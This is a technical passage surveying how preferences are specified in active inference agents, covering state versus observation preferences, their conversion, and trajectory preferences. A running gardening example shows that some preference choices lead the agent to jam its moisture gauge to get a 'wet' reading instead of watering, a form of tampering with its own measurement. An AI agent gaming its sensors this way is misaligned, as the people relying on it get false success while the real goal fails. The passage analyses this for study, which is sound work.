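A designer can't give an agent a preference for a state that the agent's model doesn't contain. Champion and colleagues point out that the agent needs a full generative model before it can have preferred states, and that it may have to learn the structure of that model first. Da Costa and colleagues recommend preferences over observations when the model is unknown or its set of states is still changing.

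The gardening designer could assign a low probability to a jammed gauge only because someone had thought of jamming and added it to the model. If someone later revises the model, the designer has to revise $C_s$ too. For example, if an engineer splits wet soil with an intact gauge into two states, one for water from the hose and one for rain, and divides the preference of 0.98 equally between them, watering scores 1.316 instead of 0.762. The garden is the same, but soil that the agent waters now falls in the hose state, which has only half of the original preference.

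If the agent learns its own state space, there may not be any single state that a person would recognise as "wet soil".

### Success according to the agent

The other drawback is that the agent has to judge success by its own belief. Suppose now that the real gauge has rusted in the "wet" position and the hose is empty. The agent's model includes neither possibility. The agent waters, sees "wet" and raises its probability of wet soil from 0.8 to 0.97. After a second "wet" reading, the probability reaches 0.997. The soil is still dry, but the agent's belief is now close to the preferred distribution specified by $C_s$, so it has no reason to water again.

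In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026) studied a more complicated case in a driving simulator. Their agent learns a continuous state space from camera images and other driving data, then plans by predicting up to 15 steps ahead in that space. They defined its preferences over these states so that the planner would not have to translate each predicted state back into an observation. They derived the preference distribution from the states that the model inferred while an expert drove.

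The agent avoided all 28 obstacles when the simulator supplied their coordinates, and none without the coordinates and the mechanisms that used them.

Part of the problem was the preference, under which states with an obstacle in view scored 24.6 nats higher than clear-road states. The researchers had fitted it to driving on clear roads, expecting states with obstacles to look unusual and therefore undesirable. They then changed the preference to penalise those states, which corrected the ranking, but the agent still didn't avoid any obstacles.

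The remaining problem was that obstacles became harder to detect in the agent's imagined future states. A detector trained to read the presence of an obstacle from the agent's states scored 0.85 on states inferred from real images, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but 0.71 after 15 imagined steps. The agent's uncertainty, measured by disagreement among five predictors, could not serve as a warning, because it distinguished obstacles from clear road with a score of only 0.52.

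So even after the researchers corrected the preference, the agent applied it to an imagined future in which the obstacle had partly faded. Some of the measured fading may be an artefact, because they trained the detector only on states inferred from images and then applied it to imagined ones. They also tested only one trained model. Still, the case shows that a good state preference can do little if the agent's predictions leave out what the designer cares about.

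### States, observations or both

Researchers have not settled on whether to define preferences over observations or hidden states. Kenny describes the observation form as standard in the literature. In 2020, Da Costa and colleagues presented the state form as the main definition, but noted that the standard software at the time, part of the SPM package, used observations.

Recent papers are just as divided. *EcoNet* (2025), which builds agents to manage household energy, measures risk against preferred observations. So does *Normative active inference* (2025), which applies the framework to legal questions in AI governance. Kouw's T-maze agent, whose goal was to observe a reward, belongs in the same group.

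*Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) and *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) define preferences over future states. Both also subtract a novelty term, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about the parameters of its own model. This term gives the agent a reason to explore that doesn't depend on its preferences.

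*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) allows preferences over both hidden states and observations. It introduces G with risk over states alone, but the objective it then develops includes a separate preference distribution for each. A designer who uses both distributions has to make sure they are compatible.

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, suggest defining preferences over observations when the agent sees only part of the world and over states when it sees everything. Other researchers use state preferences even when the agent sees only part of the world. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries do so, and test their method in environments that include a partially observable grid world. The agent in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* also has preferred states,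 although it can't always see whether there is food.

Torresan and colleagues also complain that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify preferences. They compared four agents in a grid world, varying how sharply the preference peaked at the goal and whether it included intermediate goals. Agents with intermediate goals performed best but learned less about how their actions changed the environment. All four agents had preferences over states, so the experiment couldn't show what difference the choice of variable makes.

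When these papers explain that choice, they give practical reasons. Torresan and colleagues chose fully observed states to study how agents learn transitions, and Kwon and colleagues chose latent states because their planner already used them. Neither reason has much to do with what a designer wants the preference to refer to.

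## When one kind of preference can be converted into the other

The choice between preferences over states and preferences over observations would matter less if a designer could convert one into the other. Champion and colleagues work out when this is possible. Any preference over states yields a preference over observations, but a preference over observations may correspond to no preference over states or to a great many, and even a correct conversion can change what the agent does.

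### From states to observations

The target distribution covers states and observations together, so it must specify which observations should accompany each state. Champion and colleagues assume that the target has the same likelihood as the generative model. The agent is supposed to reach certain states and then observe whatever those states normally produce. The preferred probability of an observation is therefore its probability in each state, averaged using the preferred probabilities of the states:

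$$C_o(o) = \sum_s P(o\mid s)\,C_s(s), \qquad\text{or}\qquad C_o = A\,C_s$$

The gardener's $C_s$ gave 0.98 to wet soil with an intact gauge and 0.01 to dry soil with either kind of gauge. The preference for a "wet" reading is then

$$0.98\times 0.9 + 0.01\times 0.1 + 0.01\times 1 = 0.893$$

It is lower than 0.98 mainly because an intact gauge over wet soil reads "dry" one time in ten.

If the designer gives the agent this $C_o$ and discards $C_s$, watering scores 0.417 and jamming the gauge scores 0.113, so the agent jams the gauge. With the original $C_s$, the scores were 0.762 and 4.605, and it watered. The choice changes because the converted preference has only one number for each of the two readings, with no record of how much of the 0.893 came from wet soil.

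### From observations back to states

Going the other way means solving $C_o = A\,C_s$ for $C_s$. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations in which this fails:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}0.6 & 0.4\\ 0.4 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_o = \begin{pmatrix}0.8\\0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

If $c$ is the preference for the first state, then $0.6c + 0.4(1-c)$ must equal 0.8, so $c$ is 2 and the preference for the second state is −1, and these can't be probabilities. Rescaling them doesn't help, because this $A$ has an inverse, so no other pair of numbers solves the equation.

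An agent makes the first observation 60% of the time in the first state and 40% of the time in the second. Any mixture of the two states produces it between 40% and 60% of the time, so the first entry of $C_o$ has to lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and cannot be 0.8. In general, the compatible preferences over observations are the weighted averages of the columns of A.

The gauge example has the opposite problem. Its four states produce a "wet" reading with probabilities 0.9, 0.1, 1 and 1, so any preference for "wet" between 0.1 and 1 is compatible with some $C_s$, and usually with infinitely many. A preference of 0.9 could mean certainly wet soil with an intact gauge, or certainly dry soil with a gauge that is jammed with probability 8/9.

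A preference of 0.99 is worse. Under the shared likelihood, an intact gauge reads "wet" at most 90% of the time, so the average can reach 0.99 only if jammed gauges receive at least 0.9 of the total preference. Yet the designer presumably meant 0.99 as a strong demand for wet soil.

Champion and colleagues conclude that a designer who needs both kinds of preference can choose $C_o$ freely only when A is a permutation matrix, which pairs each state with exactly one observation and vice versa. This is right when there are equally many states and observations. If there are more states than observations, it is enough that every observation has at least one state that is certain to produce it. The designer can then choose any $C_o$, but that choice no longer determines a unique $C_s$.

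An agent can still run with preferences over observations alone, since it never has to solve for $C_s$. The restriction applies to derivations that use both distributions and to agents that have both. Designers of such agents can check whether the two are compatible by multiplying $C_s$ by A and comparing the result with $C_o$. Champion and colleagues leave open whether preferences an agent learns from experience would pass this test.

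### Why risk over states is never the smaller

When $C_o$ does come from $C_s$ through the shared likelihood, the two risks have a fixed relationship. Let $T(o,s) = P(o\mid s)\,C_s(s)$ be the full target. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
D_{KL}[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_s(s)] &= D_{KL}[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,T(o,s)] \\
&= D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_o(o)] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,T(s\mid o)]\big]}_{\text{gap}}
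\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the agent's prediction and the target both contain $P(o\mid s)$, which cancels in their ratio. The second line splits each joint distribution into a distribution over observations and a distribution over states given the observation. The gap is an average of divergences, so it can't be negative, and risk over states is at least as large as risk over observations. Ambiguity is identical in the two forms of G, so the same inequality holds for G as a whole.

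The gap measures how much two beliefs about the state differ after the same observation. $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is the agent's belief, and $T(s\mid o)$ is the belief of someone who started from $C_s$. After jamming the gauge, the agent knows that a "wet" reading comes from a jammed gauge over dry soil. Under $T$, that explanation has a probability of about 0.011, while wet soil with an intact gauge has about 0.988, so the gap is 4.49 nats. For watering, it is only 0.345 nats.

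Da Costa and colleagues had already published this identity in 2020. They used it to justify replacing risk over states with risk over observations, assuming that the gap is close to zero. They describe the gap as the divergence between the "predicted and true posterior", but the identity holds only if the posterior they call true starts from the preferred states. Perfect inference therefore doesn't remove the gap, although their wording suggests that it would. In the garden, the gap is largest for the action that the designer wanted to rule out.

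### Minimising the bound

The state form of G is an upper bound on the observation form, but the policy that minimises the state form does not always minimise the observation form. An example with three states is enough to show this. Champion and colleagues' remark that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the quantity it bounds is therefore false for an agent choosing among policies.

Suppose states 1 and 2 always produce observation x, and state 3 always produces observation y. The designer sets $C_s$ = (0.70, 0.05, 0.25), which gives $C_o$ = (0.75, 0.25). One policy is certain to reach state 2 and the other state 3. Ambiguity is zero for both, so G equals the risk.

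| Policy | G with preferences over states | G with preferences over observations |
|---|---|---|
| Reach state 2 | ln(1/0.05) = 2.996 | ln(1/0.75) = 0.288 |
| Reach state 3 | ln(1/0.25) = 1.386 | ln(1/0.25) = 1.386 |

The state form favours state 3, and the observation form favours state 2. The values in both columns satisfy the bound. State 2 does well under the observation form because it produces observations similar to those of state 1, which the designer wanted most, but it does badly under the state form because the designer hardly wanted state 2 itself.

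The bound guarantees only that a policy's score over observations is no higher than its score over states. A policy with a low score over states therefore also has a low score over observations, but another policy may have a lower one. In the garden, watering scores 0.762 over states, so it can score at most 0.762 over observations. It actually scores 0.417, while jamming scores 0.113. The ranking reverses when the policy with the lower observation score has the larger gap between its two scores, and the gaps differ by more than the observation scores do. Jamming's observation score is 0.304 nats lower than watering's, but its gap is 4.147 nats larger, so watering has the lower score over states.

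The remark holds, at least for risk, when some policy makes the agent's predicted states match $C_s$ exactly. Both risks are then zero for that policy, and neither can go lower. The derivations of the state form rely on this strong assumption, but neither the gardener nor the agent in the three-state example satisfies it.

The remark appears in both the 2024 preprint and the version that *Neural Computation* published in 2026. The published version adds a more careful discussion, which treats it as an open empirical question whether agents behave differently when they minimise the state form instead of the observation form, and advises against mapping directly from one to the other. No experiment is needed to answer that question, because the three-state example already does.

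### What each definition recovers

The reason Champion and colleagues care about the bound is that the literature contains four formulas for G, and authors often move between them as though they were the same. Two of them are risk plus ambiguity, over observations or over states. A third is information gain and pragmatic value. The fourth combines the entropy of the predicted states with an "expected energy", and contains the bonus for keeping several future states possible:

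$$-H[Q(s\mid\pi)] - \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}[\ln T(o,s)]$$

They define G first as one kind of risk plus ambiguity, then as the other kind plus ambiguity, and ask which of the remaining formulas follow from each definition.

| | G defined with risk over observations | G defined with risk over states |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations plus ambiguity | The definition | Lower bound only |
| Information gain and pragmatic value | Equal | Lower bound only |
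| Risk over states plus ambiguity | Upper bound only | The definition |
| Entropy and expected energy | Upper bound only | Equal |
| Derivation from a more basic assumption | None known | Yes |

By their count, the observation definition recovers all four formulas and the state definition recovers two. They count upper bounds but not lower bounds, because minimising a lower bound on G need not minimise G. But an upper bound can also rank policies differently from G, so it is hard to see why it should count. If upper bounds are excluded, each definition recovers two formulas, and the state definition has the advantage of a derivation.

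All four forms agree if A is the identity matrix, so that each state produces its own observation and nothing else. An observation then identifies the state, the two explanations of the observation coincide, and the gap is zero. Champion and colleagues discuss 2023 work by Friston and co-authors that derives agreement differently, from the physics of systems with almost no random fluctuation. The ambiguity term is redundant in such systems, but Friston and co-authors keep it in applications so that agents seek out unambiguous situations. In a discrete model, low noise alone isn't enough for the forms to agree. The three-state example has no noise, but the forms disagree because two states produce the same observation.

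Champion and colleagues call preferences over states "safer" when a designer needs both kinds, because $C_s$ always gives a valid $C_o$. But they think preferences over observations will often be more practical, for example when a neural network has learned the hidden states and a single variable may mix several features of the world. The safer option may therefore be unavailable in the systems where a designer would most want it. "Safer" here means only that the mathematics stays consistent, and a consistent $C_s$ can still favour a jammed gauge.

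### Supplying the missing information

Some researchers convert preferences over observations into preferences over states by adding an assumption about which states should accompany the preferred observations. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) suggests a practical version for agents built with neural networks, which infers preferred states from preferred observations using a model of $P(s\mid o)$. Preferred observations are easy to specify, because a snapshot of the environment in the right condition is enough, but they are hard to match when each observation has many dimensions.

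That model needs a starting belief about the states, and this belief can change what the agent does. Suppose the designer prefers a "wet" reading with probability 0.99, and infers preferred states by asking which states would explain each reading. If the starting belief treats all four states as equally likely, about two-thirds of the preference goes to jammed gauges. The agent then jams the gauge, which scores 1.109 against 1.427 for watering. If the starting belief gives the gauge only a 1% chance of being jammed, and the soil is equally likely to be wet or dry, the agent waters, which scores 0.381 against 4.625 for jamming. The preferred readings are the same in both cases. The agent waters in the second case because the starting belief includes the designer's knowledge that gauges rarely jam, which $C_o$ doesn't contain.

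This method doesn't invert the first conversion, either. With four equally likely states, multiplying the inferred $C_s$ by A gives a preference of 0.93 for "wet", not the original 0.99.

Theoretical work more commonly multiplies $C_o$ by the agent's own posterior over states. Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, defines the target as $C_o(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, and *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) uses a similar product. This makes the gap zero by construction and does not restrict $C_o$. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, starts with an arbitrary distribution over states given observations, shows that choosing the agent's own posterior removes the gap, and notes that the best choice depends on which actions the agent is evaluating.

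That dependence is a serious drawback for a designer who cares about the soil. A 0.99 preference for a "wet" reading becomes a preference of about 0.97 for wet soil when the agent considers watering, but a preference of at least 0.99 for dry soil with a jammed gauge when it considers jamming. The target for each policy is built from the states that would explain the reading under that policy, so no policy can be penalized for reaching the wrong state.

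A designer also cannot combine this approach with the shared likelihood. Champion and colleagues prove that if the target has both the model's likelihood and its posterior, then the preferred distribution over states must equal the agent's prior over states. The agent would then have to prefer exactly what it already expected. Their proof cancels the likelihood from both sides, so it needs an observation that every state can produce, such as the "wet" reading here. They say the theory "folds in on itself", and trace the problem to older presentations, including Parr and Friston's 2019 paper.

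### The utility that readings give to states

There is one conversion from observations to states that always works, but its result is a utility and not a probability distribution. Wei treats $\ln C_o(o)$ as the reward for an observation and averages it over the observations that a state produces:

$$U(s) = \sum_o P(o\mid s)\,\ln C_o(o)$$

A policy's pragmatic value is the average of $U(s)$ over the states that the policy is predicted to reach. Information gain depends only on the agent's model, so replacing the preference over observations with these utilities leaves G unchanged. This holds whether or not $C_o$ is compatible with any $C_s$. In the example with the impossible preferences (2, −1), the utilities are ordinary values, −0.778 and −1.055.

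For the gardener with a 0.99 preference for a "wet" reading, the utilities are as follows.

| | Wet soil, intact gauge | Dry soil, intact gauge | Wet soil, jammed gauge | Dry soil, jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a "wet" reading | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Utility $U(s)$ | −0.470 | −4.146 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| Preference proportional to $e^{U(s)}$ | 0.239 | 0.006 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

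The expected utility is −1.205 for watering and −0.010 for jamming. Jammed gauges have the highest value in the table under the agent's objective, even though the designer may never have thought about them.

The last row turns the utilities into a preference distribution over states, using the formula from *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* with β = 1. This step is no longer exact, because the state form of G has a bonus for the entropy of predicted states, while the observation form has one for the entropy of predicted observations. An agent that used this distribution in the state form would still jam the gauge, by 0.974 to 1.993. As β grows, the distribution approaches an even split between the two jammed states.

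Wei uses the utilities to compare active inference with a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises expected reward while accounting for what it will learn along the way. Finding such a policy takes a great deal of computation. A simpler planner ignores how later observations will improve its decisions. Wei proves that, under certain assumptions, adding information gain to the simpler planner's reward gives a smaller upper bound on how far it falls short of the Bayes-optimal agent. This supports the idea that information gain stands in for the value of learning, though a smaller bound doesn't prove that the shortfall itself is smaller in any particular case.

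Wei assumes, among other things, that the rewards are large enough relative to the information available. Otherwise the agent may collect information it doesn't need. If the designer sets $C_o(o) \propto e^{\lambda R(o)}$, the agent in effect maximises expected reward plus $1/\lambda$ times information gain, so a larger λ gives information gain less weight. But Wei judges success by the reward that $C_o$ implies. By that standard, jamming the gauge is optimal, and a Bayes-optimal agent with the same reward would do it too.

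No choice of numbers for $C_o$ can make wet soil with an intact gauge the best of the four states. The utility of that state is 0.9 times the log-preference for "wet" plus 0.1 times the log-preference for "dry", while the utility of a state with a jammed gauge is the full log-preference for "wet". Wet soil with an intact gauge can have the higher utility only if the designer prefers "dry" readings, and then dry soil with an intact gauge has higher utility still. The same applies to any state whose column in A is an average of other states' columns. Under a mild preference for "wet", the agent may still water the soil, but only for the information.

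States with identical columns, such as wet and dry soil under a jammed gauge, get the same utility whatever $C_o$ is. Changing the preference to 0.7 moves both utilities from −0.010 to −0.357.

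## Preferences over trajectories and final states

So far the gardening agent has made one choice, and its preferences have applied to the result. Most agents plan several steps ahead, so a designer also has to decide when a preference applies. The four main options are shown here for hidden states, but each also works for observations.

| What the designer specifies | Risk of a policy with $T$ steps |
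|---|---|
| One distribution, reused at every step | $\sum_\tau D_{KL}[Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,C(s_\tau)]$ |
| A different distribution for each step | $\sum_\tau D_{KL}[Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,C_\tau(s_\tau)]$ |
| A joint distribution over whole paths | $D_{KL}[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,C(s_{1:T})]$ |
| A distribution over the end state alone | $D_{KL}[Q(s_T\mid\pi)\,\Vert\,C(s_T)]$ |

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) interprets a single preference distribution as the *stationary distribution* of the process, the long-run pattern of states that the agent tries to bring about. The vector **c** in the earlier models of 2012 and 2013 specified only the end state. Nuijten and colleagues describe a newer version of this idea, in which a higher-level state supplies distributions for the first and last states and the agent infers what should happen in between.

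A *trajectory preference* is a joint distribution over whole paths. Some formulas that look like trajectory preferences only combine separate preferences for each step. For example, *Active Inference-Enabled Agentic Closed-Loop ISAC with Long-Horizon Planning* (2026), which concerns systems that combine sensing with communication, defines a goal distribution over a whole planning horizon as a product of one factor per step. What is desirable at one step therefore can't depend on what happened at another.

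### Staying and switching

Suppose an agent starts in place A or place B with equal probability, and the designer wants it to stay where it is. The designer can write this as a joint preference over two steps that favors being at A twice or at B twice.

| | A, then A | A, then B | B, then A | B, then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint preference | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| Predicted if the agent stays | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
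| Predicted if the agent switches | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Staying has a risk of ln(0.5/0.49), or 0.020 nats, and switching has a risk of ln(0.5/0.01), or 3.912 nats. But when the preference is applied to each step separately, it gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each at both steps. Both policies match those probabilities, so both have zero risk and the agent has no reason to stay.

Even with different numbers for each step, the two staying paths cannot both score better than both switching paths. The risk of a path that is certain to happen is $-\ln C_1(s_1) - \ln C_2(s_2)$. The risks of the two staying paths therefore add up to one term for each place at each step, which is also the total for the two switching paths.

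Nor does it help to multiply the two step preferences together and treat the product as a preference over paths. The risk is then

$$D_{KL}\Big[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)\,\Big\|\,\prod_\tau C_\tau(s_\tau)\Big] = \sum_\tau D_{KL}[Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)\,\|\,C_\tau(s_\tau)] + \Big(\sum_\tau H[Q(s_\tau\mid\pi)] - H[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi)]\Big)$$

The term in large brackets measures how strongly the states at different steps depend on one another. Here it adds ln 2 for both policies, because the first place determines the second whether the agent stays or switches.

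Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If always going left and always going right are both optimal under a Markov reward, then so is any policy that goes left in some states and right in others, even though such a policy fails the task. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that no Markov reward can capture certain orderings of trajectories. They also provide an algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

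Putting the relevant history into the state avoids the problem. If each hidden state records the agent's previous place as well as its present one, an ordinary preference at the second step can favour "was at A, is at A" and "was at B, is at B". Kenny similarly adds a tag to each state for the action under way. This makes the model larger, since recording one earlier place doubles the number of states here and recording ten multiplies it by 1,024.

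### Two routes to the same garden

The gardening agent now has two more actions. "Wait" changes nothing, and "repair" frees a jammed gauge without affecting the soil. The agent can water the soil and wait twice, or it can jam the gauge, repair it and then water. Either way, it ends with an intact gauge and an 80% chance of wet soil.

Suppose the designer uses the earlier $C_s$, which gave 0.98 to wet soil with an intact gauge and 0.01 to dry soil with either kind of gauge. The table compares three ways of applying it. The joint preference gives 0.98 to the path with wet soil and an intact gauge at all three steps, gives 0.01 to the path with dry soil and an intact gauge at all three steps, and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the other 62 paths. Each score includes the ambiguity at every step.

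| Preference | G for water, wait, wait | G for jam, repair, water |
|---|---|---|
| End state alone | 1.412 | 1.087 |
| Same preference at every step | 2.286 | 10.297 |
| Joint preference over paths | 1.412 | 8.882 |

If the agent has a preference over the final state alone, it takes the detour. Both policies have a risk of 0.437, but a jammed gauge's readings are perfectly predictable, so jamming the gauge for one step reduces ambiguity by 0.325 nats. If the designer counted ambiguity only at the end, the two policies would tie.

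Reusing the preference makes the agent water immediately, because the detour leaves the soil dry for two steps and both steps are penalized. This has nothing to do with protecting the gauge. Suppose the hose doesn't work until the third step, so the soil will be dry for two steps whatever the agent does. Waiting twice and then watering scores 10.622. The detour scores lower, at 10.297, so the agent takes it again.

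The designer can prevent this without a joint preference by lowering the preference for dry soil with a jammed gauge to below about 0.007 at every step, because the designer objects to a particular state and not to a relation between states. The designer does need a joint preference if the agent should leave the gauge as it found it, perhaps because another gardener sometimes jams it on purpose. This is the same problem as staying and switching, with "intact" and "jammed" in place of A and B.

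### Preferences over external trajectories

Trajectory preferences are central to the theory of Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*. Their agent has a prediction model, which gives the probability of external states and observations for each sequence of actions, and a preference model over the same variables. In their main discrete example, the designer specifies preferences over trajectories of external states and then uses the likelihood to derive preferences over observations:

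$$C(s_{1:T}, o_{1:T}) = C(s_{1:T})\prod_\tau P(o_\tau\mid s_\tau)$$

This is the conversion $C_o = A\,C_s$ applied to a whole path, again with a shared likelihood. If $\eta$ stands for everything the agent has observed and done so far, the score of a policy is

$$G(\pi) = D_{KL}[Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi,\eta)\,\|\,C(s_{1:T}\mid\eta)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(s_{1:T}\mid\pi,\eta)}\big[H[P(o_{1:T}\mid s_{1:T})]\big]$$

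They derive this from a description of how an agent and its environment behave together. Bayes' rule gives an exact expression for how improbable a course of action is:

$$-\ln P(\pi\mid\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{P(s,o\mid\pi,\eta)}\big[\ln P(o\mid s,\pi,\eta) + \ln P(s\mid\pi,\eta) - \ln P(\pi\mid s,o,\eta) - \ln P(s,o\mid\eta)\big]$$

Here $s$ and $o$ are whole trajectories. The derivation assumes a "precise agent", whose observations and actions follow with certainty from a detailed enough account of the world outside it. The first and third terms are then zero, because each is the logarithm of 1. The other two make up the expected free energy, which splits into ambiguity and risk over paths.

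The same assumption makes the ambiguity zero as well, because a complete external trajectory leaves no uncertainty about the observations. The derivation therefore justifies minimising risk over paths, but it doesn't show why an agent with a coarser model should add an ambiguity term.

The word "preference" also has an unusual meaning in this derivation. It refers to $P(s,o\mid\eta)$, the distribution of what happens, averaged over everything the agent might do. An agent that habitually jams its gauge would therefore count as preferring paths with a jammed gauge. A designer uses the formula in reverse, first writing down the desired paths and then building an agent to pursue them.

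At each step the agent has to work out what its preferences imply given what has already happened, which Da Costa and colleagues call preferential inference. This works well for the agent that should stay put. Once it knows it started at A, its preference for A at the second step rises from 0.5 to 0.98.

The gardener's joint preference does worse. Suppose the gauge jams by accident at the first step. All 16 paths that begin with dry soil and a jammed gauge have the same tiny preference, so after conditioning on the accident, the agent prefers every continuation equally, whether or not the soil gets wet. A designer who uses trajectory preferences has to specify what should follow a failure, even one that should be rare.

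Their demonstration doesn't test any of this, because the agent has the same preference at both steps. In their T-maze, the agent can visit two locations, and each step in one arm pays $1,000 while each step in the other costs $1,000. The active inference agent checks the cue and then collects $1,000. An agent that maximises reward plus information gain is just as willing to try an arm first, since that also reveals where the money is. It ends up with $0, $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability.

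### Matching a target distribution

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, also define goals over sequences, but they use a simpler objective. They collect all of an agent's inputs into $x$ and its internal variables, such as inferred states, into $z$. The agent minimises the divergence between the distribution that actually occurs and a target distribution $\tau$:

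$$D_{KL}[p(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)]$$

A target for inputs alone can depend on the whole history:

$$\tau(x_{1:T}) = \prod_t \tau(x_t\mid x_{1:t-1})$$

To make an agent stay put, the designer would give places A and B a probability of 0.5 each at the first step, and then give 0.98 to whichever place the agent was in at the previous step. Many familiar methods cannot express this preference because they make each factor proportional to $e^{r(x_t)}$, where the reward $r$ depends only on the present input.

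Hafner and colleagues distinguish matching a target distribution from maximising the probability of inputs under it. They argue that active inference maximises this probability once the agent has nothing left to learn. In the gauge example, suppose watering always works and the designer prefers a "wet" reading with probability 0.9, which is how often an intact gauge over wet soil gives one. Watering then matches the target exactly and has zero divergence, while jamming has a divergence of 0.105 nats. An agent that matches the target therefore waters, but one that minimises G over observations jams the gauge, because ambiguity raises the score for watering to 0.325.

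Matching protects the soil here only because the value of the preference suits the gauge. If the designer raises it above about 0.96, jamming becomes the closer match.

Matching a target distribution can also express goals that no Markov reward can. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* observes that no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the target gives each move a probability of one third, that policy has zero divergence from it and every other mixture has more.

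*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that the joint divergence over inputs and internal variables is an upper bound on the divergence for inputs alone. Minimising the joint divergence therefore carries the same risk as minimising the state form of G instead of the observation form.

A larger concern for designers is that Hafner and colleagues deliberately use the target as both the agent's model of the world and its preferences, rather than separating forecast from target. As the model learns, the agent comes to seek inputs it can predict, and the paper suggests that a sufficiently expressive model could make task rewards optional. This is a problem for a designer who wants wet soil, because a gardening agent that learned its model during a drought might be satisfied with dry soil. The designer can multiply the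 target by a reward factor to restore the original goal, but someone must then specify that factor. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments of its own.

### A separate target for each step

Writing a joint preference by hand quickly becomes impractical. The gardener's four states and ten steps give more than a million possible paths. A separate distribution for each step needs only 40 numbers and works well when the designer already knows a good route.

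Torresan and colleagues measured how much it helps. Their agents started in the top left corner of a 3 × 3 grid and had to reach the bottom right. Each agent could see its location but had to learn where its actions led. An episode lasted five steps, including the starting position, so an agent had exactly the four moves it needed to arrive. Only six of the 256 possible four-move sequences reached the goal.

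The researchers trained ten agents for 200 episodes in each of four conditions. A "hard" goal put nearly all the preference on one cell, while a "soft" goal also gave some to nearby cells. With "goal shaping", the agent had a different target for each step. Without it, the agent used the final target at every step.

| Preference | Success in reaching the final cell |
|---|---|
| Hard goals, a target for each step | All ten agents in every episode from the eighth onwards |
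| Soft goals, a target for each step | Slower to learn, with some failures even after episode 17 |
| Soft goal, reused at every step | At least 60% of agents in most later episodes, after a sharp drop near episode 50 |
| Hard goal, reused at every step | Similar, with a smaller drop but slightly fewer successes overall |

The paper reports that, without goal shaping, agents reached the goal 15% of the time with soft goals and 14.2% with hard goals. These figures appear to be shares of all steps, which would explain why they look much worse than the other results. An agent can be in the final cell for at most one step in five, so the figures would correspond to success in about 75% and 71% of episodes.

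Agents that reused one target at every step did worse partly because KL divergence can favor policies whose outcomes the agent can't predict. Suppose the target gives the final cell a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A policy that the agent knows will reach the final cell on the fourth move spends three steps in cells with a probability of 0.01, for a total risk of 13.90. If the agent has no idea where another policy leads, it predicts every cell with equal probability, and the total risk is only 7.62. The unfamiliar policy therefore scores better even if it never reaches the goal. A suitable target for each step fixes this by reducing the known policy's total risk to 0.33.

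Two things kept this from ruining the agents' performance. A second term in the policy score penalised unfamiliar policies, and the agents summed probabilities across policies when they chose an action, so one badly scored policy had limited influence. The mistake also had a benefit, because agents that tried an unfamiliar policy learned where it led.

Goal shaping removed much of that exploration. Agents with hard goals at each step settled on a single route and learned less about the rest of the grid, as measured by how far their learned transition probabilities diverged from the true ones. Agents without goal shaping found all six routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest that these agents might cope better if something blocked a path, but they didn't test this.

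### Working backwards from an intended state

A designer who knows which state an agent should reach, but not how to get there, can specify that end state and let the agent plan the path. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023; published in *Neural Computation* in 2025) turns this into a method called *inductive planning*. The agent has ordinary preferences **c** over outcomes, which apply throughout the path, and a separate *intended state* **h**, a hidden state that it should eventually reach.

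The method works backwards from **h**. It first reduces the transition tables to a list of which moves are possible, counting a move as possible if its probability exceeds a small threshold $\varepsilon$. It then finds every state from which the agent could reach **h** in one step, in two steps, and so on:

$$I_0=\{h\},\qquad I_{n+1}=I_n\cup\{s : P(s'\mid s,a)>\varepsilon \text{ for some action } a \text{ and some } s'\in I_n\}$$

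The search stops when the set includes the agent's current state. If this first happens at $I_n$, the intended state is $n$ steps away, and the next state has to belong to $I_{n-1}$ for the agent to stay on a shortest path. The agent adds a large cost $k$ to G for each policy, multiplied by the probability that the policy leads outside that set:

$$P(\pi)\propto e^{-G(\pi)-k\,Q(s_{t+1}\notin I_{n-1}\mid\pi)}$$

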